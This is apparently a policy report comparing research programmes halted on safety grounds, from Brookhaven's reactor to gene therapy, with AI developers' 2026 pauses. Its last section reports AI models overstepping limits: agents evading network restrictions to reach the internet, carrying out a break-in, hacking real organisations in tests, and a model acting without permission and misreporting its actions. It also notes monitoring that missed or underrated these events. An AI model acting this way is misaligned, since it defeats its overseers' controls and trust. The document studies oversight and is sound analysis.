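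Rewards for the project's own staff are harder to evaluate. Around 2007, Merck's head of research, Peter Kim, offered stock options to scientists who gave up on failing drugs, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of the effect. AstraZeneca, which had rewarded teams for the number of drugs they moved forward, made a wider change from 2011 and encouraged them to look for reasons to stop. Morgan and colleagues, writing about their own company in 2018, reported that the share of drug candidates that got through Phase III trials rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

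AstraZeneca also changed how it chose drugs and patients, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the new incentives. A company's success rate may also improve even if it abandons many good drugs along with the bad ones. An AI developer could start with a modest version of the reward. It could guarantee the staff of a terminated project their jobs, their bonuses and a place on the next project, so that reporting a fatal fault would not cost them money.

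### Boards that stop too much

A board that avoids all these pressures can instead become biased toward ending projects, because people will blame it for a harmful approval but may never notice a mistaken termination. This bias is most likely when the board has no stake in a project's success, as with a government regulator or an outside panel.

In 2006, Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported that a programme built around a short checklist had cut bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units by up to 66%. In 2007, the federal office that protects research subjects objected that the researchers had not obtained a full ethics review or patients' consent. The work stopped until the office changed its position in February 2008. Because doctors were only following established advice about washing hands and cleaning skin, the office put a proven benefit at risk while protecting patients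 from almost no harm.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tried to measure excessive caution in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). By convention, American drug trials allow a 2.5% chance of a useless drug appearing to work. Weighing the harm of approving bad drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones, they calculated that the best figure was between about 24% and 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

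An AI review board should be much more willing to end a project that could cause a catastrophe than one whose worst likely failure is a faulty program. It should write down the expected losses from each termination, including benefits that people outside the company would miss, and name someone to argue for those people before it votes. A second panel could later re-examine a sample of the terminated projects, using the saved evidence and any better tests developed since. If the panel often found faults that the developer could have fixed, the board would have a reason to raise its threshold for termination.

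## Research programmes halted on safety grounds in other fields

AI review boards are too new for anyone to know how long their terminations last, but other fields have a longer history of halting research. This section covers six cases from nuclear physics, climate science, biology and medicine. Three programmes ended: a research reactor in New York State, a Harvard experiment on cooling the planet, and work towards "mirror" bacteria. Early genetic engineering, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania all resumed in some form.

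### Brookhaven's reactor, 1997–1999

The High Flux Beam Reactor at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island produced neutrons for studying the structure of materials. In January 1997, while the reactor was off for maintenance, staff found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the groundwater beside it and traced the tritium to the pool that stored used fuel. According to GAO's *Information on the Tritium Leak and Contractor Dismissal* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, the pool had leaked six to nine gallons a day for as long as 12 years. Some groundwater samples contained 32 times as much tritium as federal drinking water standards allow.

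The public was in little danger. Tritium decays fairly quickly, and GAO cites experts who expected the contaminated water to meet the drinking-water standard before it reached the edge of the site. Peter Bond, the laboratory's interim director during the crisis, recalls in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of Brookhaven National Laboratory* (2018) that the whole pool held roughly as much tritium as exit signs on aircraft did at the time. He is not a neutral witness, but the official reviews agree with him about the danger.

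The delay in finding the leak did more damage. In early 1994, an engineer had proposed drilling monitoring wells near the reactor for $15,000 to $30,000, and officials gave the idea a low priority. Later that year, staff promised the county they would install the wells, but did not do so until July 1996. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, dismissed the contractor that had run it for 50 years, saying the public no longer trusted it.

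Two local politicians, Senator Alfonse D'Amato and Representative Michael Forbes, then persuaded Congress to forbid the department to spend money on a restart. Forbes had told employees in July 1997 that the reactor was safe and should reopen, but by September he wanted it closed permanently. D'Amato faced an election in 1998. Bond recalls that two members of a community group with an office at the laboratory had accused both men of exploiting the leak to improve their poor environmental records.

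The technical advice favoured restarting the reactor. In 1997, a committee advising the department recommended a quick restart. In February 1999, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that running the reactor would not endanger the public, the workers or the environment. The department was preparing a formal study of the environmental effects, which the laboratory's director was sure would support reopening. But Physics Today's *DOE Shuts Brookhaven Lab's HFBR in a Triumph of Politics Over Science* (2000) reports that the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, also heard from celebrity campaigners, including the actor Alec Baldwin. On 16 November 1999, Richardson closed the reactor permanently without releasing the study.

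In the announcement relayed in *HFBR Closed* (Shapiro, 1999), Richardson said he did not believe the reactor threatened the public or the environment. He was closing it because Congress had blocked a restart three years in a row, research could not resume before 2002, and other facilities could do the work. Keeping the reactor on standby also cost nearly $23 million a year, compared with about $27 million to run it, so three years of suspension had saved very little. Officials had estimated that closing it would cost $178 million, as much as nearly eight years on standby.

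The closure has lasted. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Why is the High Flux Beam Reactor Being Decommissioned?* says workers removed the fuel and control rod blades and sent most of the research equipment to other laboratories, some of them abroad. The building will stand for up to 65 years while its radioactivity decays. However, the substitutes for the reactor were not as good as Richardson had suggested. The main new neutron source opened in 2006, and *Life after the leak* (Crease, 2022) reports that it has more applicants than it can serve and that American neutron research remains stunted. The closure was probably a wrongful termination, because the reactor was useful and nobody with the relevant expertise had found it unsafe.

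### Harvard's stratospheric experiment, 2021–2024

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with fine particles high in the atmosphere. Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a plan to release up to about two kilograms of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. In 2019, Harvard set up an outside committee to advise on whether and how the experiment should proceed.

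The first flight, planned for June 2021 from northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment. Swedish Space Corporation's *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* confirmed that the balloon would release nothing. The corporation, which owned the launch site, also called the committee's approval a "basic prerequisite" for the flight. This gave the committee something close to a veto, although it could only advise Harvard.

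The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Sami people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking the committee to cancel the flight. The council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned that the technology itself could have catastrophic consequences. The objection was to where the research might lead, so a safer test flight would not have answered it.

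On 31 March 2021, the Swedish corporation announced that it would not conduct the flight. The committee had recommended consulting the Swedish public first and had not advised Harvard to end the project. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) quotes the committee as expecting the consultation to delay the launch until 2022. Fountain and Flavelle (2021) likewise reported that the committee wanted flights suspended until it could make a final recommendation.

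The SCoPEx balloon never flew. *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's official statement by Shaw and Stock, dates the research team's decision to suspend work to August 2023, although the committee's statement puts it in late 2023. David Keith, one of the two founding scientists, had left for the University of Chicago that year. The other, Frank Keutsch, announced on 18 March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment.

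Nobody seems to have been clearly responsible for meeting the condition for a restart. A committee member wrote in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the committee and the researchers had struggled over which of them should lead the public consultation. The member also argued that research teams need their own social scientists to do such work. Talati, who co-chaired the committee, rejects the view that SCoPEx proves oversight of small experiments can't work. Talati's position seems fair, since the committee got a hearing for people the researchers had not consulted. But a board that sets a condition nobody has the staff or the duty to meet may end a project without deciding to.

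The halt applied only to this experiment. Harvard planned to reuse the balloon platform for unrelated research and to continue studying solar geoengineering. SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) advised the university to set up new oversight if it did. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, began releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons in 2022 with no comparable review.

### Mirror bacteria, from 2024

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it either.

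In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that a mirror organism could cause exceptional harm, and urged funders not to support attempts to make one. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence. The scientists concluded that "such organisms should not be created" without compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous (quoted in The Express Tribune, *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*).

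The evidence came from what biologists know about immunity and ecology, and from work on individual mirror molecules. Nobody had built a mirror organism, so no accident had occurred. Two of the scientists, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that somebody could build one within 10 to 30 years.

Some of the scientists who signed the warning were giving up their own research. Common Dreams reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working on a mirror cell and changed direction the year before. Their warning was easier to believe because they had something to lose by it, and they also understood the work better than any outside critic.

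Stopping work on mirror bacteria meant giving up unusually little. No company depended on them for its income, and no team was close to making one. Researchers can also keep one of the field's main practical benefits without creating a living mirror organism. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) notes that they can already make mirror-image molecules that may be useful as drugs.

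Work on mirror bacteria has ended only provisionally. The scientists have no plan to resume, but they left open the possibility that new evidence would change their minds, and they can't stop anyone else. The agreement will be harder to keep when a laboratory is a year away from success. *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), the announcement from JCVI, one of the institutes involved, calls for a broad discussion with policymakers.

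### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and insert it into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill, and the committee had no legal power to stop anyone, but scientists generally complied.

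The same letter called for an international meeting. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives its dates as 24 to 27 February 1975, so the moratorium had lasted about seven months. Participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead under precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Participants advised against a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

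In *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) expected recombinant DNA techniques to transform molecular biology and to have practical uses. The people who called the halt therefore wanted it to end, and they had arranged the meeting that ended it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

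In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council let them resume in February 1977, after a panel of residents questioned experts and recommended extra safeguards.

Biologists warned about their own field in both 1974 and 2024, before anyone was hurt, but the outcomes differed. The scientists at Asilomar thought they could contain the danger, and they had no other way to get the benefits. In the terms used earlier for Heron, they judged the fault repairable. The mirror-life group concluded that nobody could reliably contain or eradicate an escaped organism, so it judged the fault inherent.

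### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2026

Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe new or stronger abilities. In 2011, for example, two teams made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters say such work helps them recognise dangerous viruses before a pandemic begins, but critics fear that it could start a pandemic.

On 17 October 2014, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Accidents at government laboratories that summer prompted the pause, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function work. The pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 and introduced an expert review of risky proposals before funding.

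The argument started again after Covid-19. Some scientists and politicians suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, which had received American research money. Nobody has established whether it did, but the suspicion greatly reduced public trust in virologists and their funders.

The US government had prepared a stricter review policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes an executive order that President Trump issued the day before. The order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

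The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025 with no new policy. That month, Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. NIH had issued notices in May and June about terminating or suspending such projects, but its staff had to apply them without the promised policy.

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), appeared almost 11 months late. It is dated 20 July 2026, and the government released it on 28 July, according to Baer's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). It says that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit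 prohibition.

Cobb (2026) reports in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy covers experiments based on what they could lead to, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of microbes. This makes it harder to avoid review by choosing an unlisted virus, but leaves more to the judgement of whoever assesses each project. The prohibition is only months old, and another president could withdraw the order behind it, just as Trump replaced his predecessor's policy. A ban on federal funding also has less effect on laboratories with other sources of funding.

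### Gene therapy at Pennsylvania, from 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with diet and medicine. In September 1999, he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, where doctors used a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into his liver. His organs failed, and he died on 17 September, four days after the treatment.

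The researchers stopped the trial themselves. *Researchers Seek Answers After Gene-Therapy Patient Dies*, in the university's alumni magazine, the Pennsylvania Gazette, reported that none of the 17 earlier participants had suffered serious side effects. But in 2005, the Justice Department alleged that earlier patients had shown toxic effects that should have ended the trial, and that the researchers had carried on and misreported the results. The university and the researchers settled the case and maintained that they had acted properly. If the allegation is true, the researchers did not apply a stopping rule that bound them and could have saved Gelsinger's life.

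The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, inspected the institute for two months and listed 18 violations. It suspended all eight of the institute's trials on 21 January 2000, four months after the death (Halim, *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*). *Gene therapy experiments put on "clinical hold"* (Ciment, 2000) reports that the FDA would lift the suspension only when the institute showed that it could follow procedures to protect patients. The institute admitted some lapses but denied that they had caused the death.

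The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000) reported that the FDA refused in March to lift the institute's suspension, and that a year after the death the institute could work only on animals and cells. The university had meanwhile brought in an independent panel and followed its advice to restructure the institute. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, the university eventually shut the programme down, and the institute's director, James Wilson, accepted five years of restrictions on his research with human subjects.

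The investigations also exposed a wider failure to report deaths and illnesses. According to Distillations, 691 volunteers in gene-therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and researchers had reported only 39 of these cases promptly. Regulators had therefore been judging the field without most of the evidence. Many of the volunteers were already very sick, so the total doesn't measure how dangerous the treatments were.

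The halt was permanent for the trial, which never restarted, and for the institute, which closed, but not for gene therapy as a field. Pennsylvania's doctors returned to it, and in 2010 they began treating leukaemia patients with genetically altered immune cells. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* credits Wilson with a part in later treatments for a muscle-wasting disease and a form of blindness. Those treatments replace the virus that killed Gelsinger with one that provokes a weaker immune reaction.

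### What the cases have in common

| Programme | Who decided | Evidence of danger | Time taken | What else favoured stopping | Did the halt last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven reactor | Energy Secretary, after Congress blocked a restart | A leak that posed little danger to the public | 2 years 10 months from discovery to closure | Lost trust, standby costs, other neutron sources | Yes |
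| SCoPEx | Launch host refused the flight; lead scientist ended the project | None from the experiment, which never flew | 3 years from refusal to ending | Sami and environmental opposition | Yes, though Harvard's wider research continued |
| Mirror bacteria | Researchers in the field | Theory and work on single molecules | Halted before any organism existed | Low cost; useful molecules available without the organism | So far, with little to test it |
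| Recombinant DNA | Researchers in the field | Possible harms only | 7 months from halt to conference | Very little | No |
| Gain-of-function research | US government, as funder | Accidents in other work; possible pandemics | 3 years 2 months for the first pause | Dispute over the origin of Covid-19, before the second halt | First halt lifted; funding ban since 2026 |
| Pennsylvania gene therapy | FDA, then the university | One death and 18 violations | 4 months from the death to a halt on all trials | Lost trust, poor reporting across the field | Yes for the institute, no for gene therapy |

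The six cases chosen here can't be used to estimate how often a halt lasts. They are well documented and differ in outcome, which makes them useful for comparison but unrepresentative. Research that an institution cancels quietly leaves historians much less evidence. One clear exception among the cases can still show that a supposed requirement isn't always necessary.

An outside authority or funder that can stop research can usually restart it, so its decision lasts only as long as its reasons or its political support. Outside bodies made the final decision at Brookhaven and the Pennsylvania institute, and those halts lasted. But the federal government, which controlled the money for gain-of-function research, paused it in 2014 and lifted the pause three years later. The Cambridge council lifted its own pause within months. Mirror life researchers stopped without an outside order, and that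 halt has held so far.

Outside control mattered most when the researchers opposed the halt. Brookhaven's scientists wanted to restart their reactor and Pennsylvania's institute wanted to resume its trials, but neither could do so without money or permission that someone else controlled. Keutsch and the mirror-life scientists chose to stop, so their cases provide little evidence about whether anyone could have forced them to. A board that expects an AI developer to resist should therefore find out what the project can't do without, such as computing power or a licence, and who could withhold it.

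Across the six programmes, the size of the measured danger was a poor predictor of whether the work ended. Gelsinger's death was the only severe harm that any of them is known to have caused, yet gene therapy research continued. The reactor closed over a leak that regulators considered harmless, and SCoPEx ended without releasing anything.

Lost trust fits these cases better. Long Island residents had learned that the laboratory had put off drilling cheap wells, and the FDA had learned that a gene-therapy institute didn't follow its own procedures. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 had raised the alarm themselves and kept much of the public's confidence. Mirror life is again the exception, because its researchers stopped without any scandal. Trust is also hard to measure, and anyone who knows that a programme ended can easily conclude that it had lost trust.

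If trust matters this much, an AI developer that hides a minor incident could lose a project it would have kept by disclosing the incident promptly. Public reaction is not a reliable test of safety, since it led to the closure of a useful reactor at Brookhaven and might let a well-liked company keep a dangerous model.

The outcomes most closely match whether researchers had substitutes. Other neutron sources existed, though not enough of them. Geoengineering researchers could continue with computer models and laboratory work, and drug researchers could use mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Biologists in 1975 had no substitute for recombinant DNA. At Pennsylvania, the original method ended and the field moved to another virus. Gain-of-function research weakens the pattern, because the government reached opposite decisions in 2017 and 2026 even though scientists had broadly similar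 alternatives both times.

A halt probably lasts when there is a substitute because fewer people lose by it. This suggests that an AI safety board will find it easier to end one model, which the developer can replace, than a whole line of research. However, the replacement may be no safer. The gene therapists' new virus lacked the old one's main fault, but Egret would not be a safer substitute for Heron because it shares Heron's training tasks and scoring.

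Two of the projects that ended were first suspended without a firm end date. Brookhaven's reactor stood idle for almost three years while its costs mounted, and SCoPEx waited about as long for a consultation that never took place. In both cases, the delay made a restart less attractive. The organisers of the recombinant DNA moratorium had called for a meeting from the start, and most of the work resumed soon after that meeting.

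No standing review board in the six cases ended a programme over the objections of the people running it. The SCoPEx committee came closest, but it had only asked for a delay. At Brookhaven, the expert reviewers favoured a restart, and a politician overruled them. Monitoring committees do get drug trials stopped, as with the heart drugs described earlier, but they judge one trial at a time.

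## What AI developers have stopped so far

AI developers have a much shorter history of halting work for safety reasons, and most of it dates from the second half of 2026. The table lists the main stops that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by early December 2026. Developers also abandon training runs for ordinary technical reasons and rarely announce it, so they may have ended some models without anyone outside the company knowing.

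| When | What stopped | Trigger | Who is said to have decided | How long | What resumed or followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Launch of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Fear that it could help people make biological weapons | Chief executive | Almost a week of tests | The launch |
| Disclosed July 2026 | OpenAI employees' access to a long-running model | The model evaded its restrictions | OpenAI, no person named | Until new safeguards were ready | Limited access |
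| July 2026 | OpenAI research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI, no person named | Different for each job | Jobs that met new security rules |
| July–August 2026 | RL training of OpenAI's latest models intended for release | The break-in, and signs that Astra was at the Critical level | OpenAI, no person named | Two weeks | The training |
| Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI's largest planned RL run | The same | OpenAI, no person named | Start date not given | The run |
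| Summer 2026 | Anthropic's external cybersecurity evaluations and riskier RL training | Its models had broken into three organisations | Anthropic, no person named | Several weeks for the training | The training |
| 20 September 2026 | Training of one OpenAI research model | An agent reached the internet | OpenAI, no person named | For good | A new run planned |
| September 2026 | Other work on OpenAI's most capable models | The same | OpenAI, no person named | Up to 11 days | Training and internal use, on 1 October |
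| 28 September 2026 | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | OpenAI; its head of safety systems gave the reasons | No new date | Further training of the base model |
| November 2026 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | No incident | Anthropic; its chief executive announced it | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

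*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of an incident with the long-running model that was an early, minor sign of later problems. Staff had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat service. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on a public code-sharing site, so the model got around the restrictions on outside access and posted them there.

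After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time. In its research clusters, it first paused every frontier model run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon opened a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August.

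OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in a post quoted by thezvi that OpenAI would meanwhile use smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about how models behaved. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it lifted the hold on 28 August. The hold lasted 39 days if it began on 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were behind the break-in.

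OpenAI used this suspension sensibly, because it had said what it wanted to learn before it restarted. But it did not name a result that would have led it to cancel the run. The hold was also less wasteful than stopping a run halfway, since OpenAI lost time but did not have to abandon a partly trained model. Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products continued throughout.

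### The model that OpenAI did not resume

On 20 September 2026 (the date in OpenAI's own report, though some reports give 2 September), an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the internet without permission. The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. It still failed to identify the person, according to Exame (2026).

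OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after the review began.

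If this alert had the highest priority, staff took about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed. Some may have assumed that the software would stop the run. A developer that adds an automatic stop therefore needs to tell staff what to do when it fails, and to practise that response.

In its safety case for this work, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the second held on 20 September but not always. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other cases of agents reaching outside services, and that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. In some cases, OpenAI's process for interpreting alerts had treated an agent's failure to get its answer as a sign that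 the agent had not reached the internet.

OpenAI later paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. It added two independent layers of controls, either of which would have prevented this access. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, using code and hints from researchers. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, The Straits Times reports.

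Exame reports that this pause lasted 11 days, which is the whole time between the incident and the restart. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run, so some of the other work may have stopped for less time. OpenAI judged for itself that its safeguards were good enough to restart. It also admitted that future models might find other gaps, since its research computers still need some outside connections to operate.

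OpenAI made a different decision about the model itself: "We will not resume training this particular model." No other entry in the table has a developer promising, after an incident, not to go back to something it was building. The promise does not depend on a better test result or a later date, which makes this the nearest case to a termination in the record. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones.

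OpenAI also noted that the scoring in this run had already penalised what the agent did. It could not simply correct a faulty score and carry on, as Heron's developer might. Perhaps it concluded that the penalty had not worked on this model and that a fresh start was safer. It may also have had a better training method ready, in which case giving up the old run would have cost it little. OpenAI's statement does not settle which of these is right, and it leaves other things open:

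- **The weights.** OpenAI promised not to train the model any further. It could keep that promise and still store the weights, study them or run the model for other purposes.
- **The starting point of the new run.** TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans a fresh run with additional alignment work. If that run starts from a copy saved a few days before the incident, OpenAI has given up a few days of training. If it starts from an earlier stage, it has given up much more.
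- **The cost.** Outsiders don't know how long the run had been going or how much computing it had used.
- **The decision-maker.** OpenAI wrote "we", without saying whether the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the directors' Safety and Security Committee made the choice.

OpenAI ended a training run, and perhaps a model, for good, but it is redesigning the project that the model belonged to. If the new run uses the same tasks and scoring, its model could learn the same behaviour.

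OpenAI has blocked even its own researchers from using the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. This model may also never be used again, but OpenAI still has that option.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that a different model had caused the incident. In pre-release tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes acted without users' permission and was not always honest about what it had done.

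PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting, states that the model performed worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and stopping it from giving up too easily. OpenAI had made this model less prone to giving up, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what it was authorised to do, according to LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*.

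OpenAI cancelled the release but kept GPT-6.1 Astra's pretrained base model for further training, so it evidently doesn't believe the fault is inherent. The fault would be inherent if persistence and overstepping always rose together, and then no later version would be both useful and safe.

The Korea Times and LBC wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release, while Associated Press (2026) called the decision a delay. Customers will not get that version but may get a later one built on the same base.

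The cancellation is still good evidence that safety tests can stop a launch at OpenAI when the date is only weeks away. The *Journal* called it a rare case of a major AI company calling off a release over safety. The cost to OpenAI was limited, however, because it had begun releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it.

### Anthropic's pauses and its delayed model

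Anthropic's first entry in the table is an early example of a chief executive delaying a launch. In February 2025, members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Amodei was then closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

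Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 came after its models had hacked into three real organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt training tasks, for several weeks. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

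Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that these changes were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism also applies to OpenAI's pauses, because each time the company decided after the event which work to stop and when to restart it.

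In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model until January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was not caused by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic used the time to move people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That figure would be more informative if Anthropic had also disclosed how serious the problems were.

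This delay is unusual because the company had no embarrassing incident to answer for. It may also hold back more work than its length suggests. METR estimated, according to ABC News, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay would postpone roughly as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before. But pretraining accounts for only part of that progress, and the company's other research continued.

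Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei recommends that the industry wait at least 60 days. He said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait, and that even a short one prevents developers from immediately using a new model to build its successor.

The 14-day limit is closer to a stopping rule than anything else in the table, because it applies to each new model whether or not anything has gone wrong. Staff don't have to decide during a crisis whether to wait. But the limit expires automatically, so if testers found a serious fault on the tenth day, somebody would still have to decide whether to keep the model out of use after the fourteenth.

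### Cruise's robotaxis

An older AI programme did end after an incident. Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It judged the cars an unreasonable risk to the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. Two days later, Cruise stopped running driverless taxis nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

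The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. It found that Cruise employees tried to show officials a video of the whole collision, but connection problems often interrupted it and the employees did not mention the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report and paid a $500,000 penalty.

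Cruise's halt was at first a suspension. In the spring of 2024, Cruise put cars back on the road in Arizona with human drivers, and in June GM provided another $850 million. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, and it expected the change to save more than $1 billion a year.

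The regulator suspended Cruise for safety reasons, acting within weeks of the collision and citing the danger. Safety contributed only indirectly to GM's decision to end the project. Cruise was testing its cars again by then, and GM did not claim that they could never be safe. But because of the collision and its handling, Cruise had lost its driverless permits in California, its leaders and more than a year in which its rival Waymo expanded. Cruise had also been losing large sums before the collision, so GM might eventually have closed it anyway.

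GM could end the programme because it supplied the money. Cruise's board had to approve the restructuring that followed, but Cruise could not have paid for a robotaxi business without GM. GM also had millions of cars to sell, so its survival did not depend on Cruise. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company in that position. Cruise also needed a permit from a motor vehicle department to run its robotaxis, and neither AI developer needs such a permit to train a model.

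Even GM continued the line of research after it ended Cruise's taxi business. It kept much of what it had learned and moved Cruise's work into driver assistance for privately owned cars. In October 2025, it announced that from 2028 it would sell a car that could drive itself on motorways while the driver looked away.

### Who made the decisions

Management announced the stops at OpenAI and Anthropic, and most were suspensions of a run, a release or a type of access. No public account names a board as the decision-maker. The best evidence of a board's influence is Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had twice requested delays, but he gave it in May 2026, before the break-in and the pauses that followed. The committee may have had an undisclosed role in those pauses.

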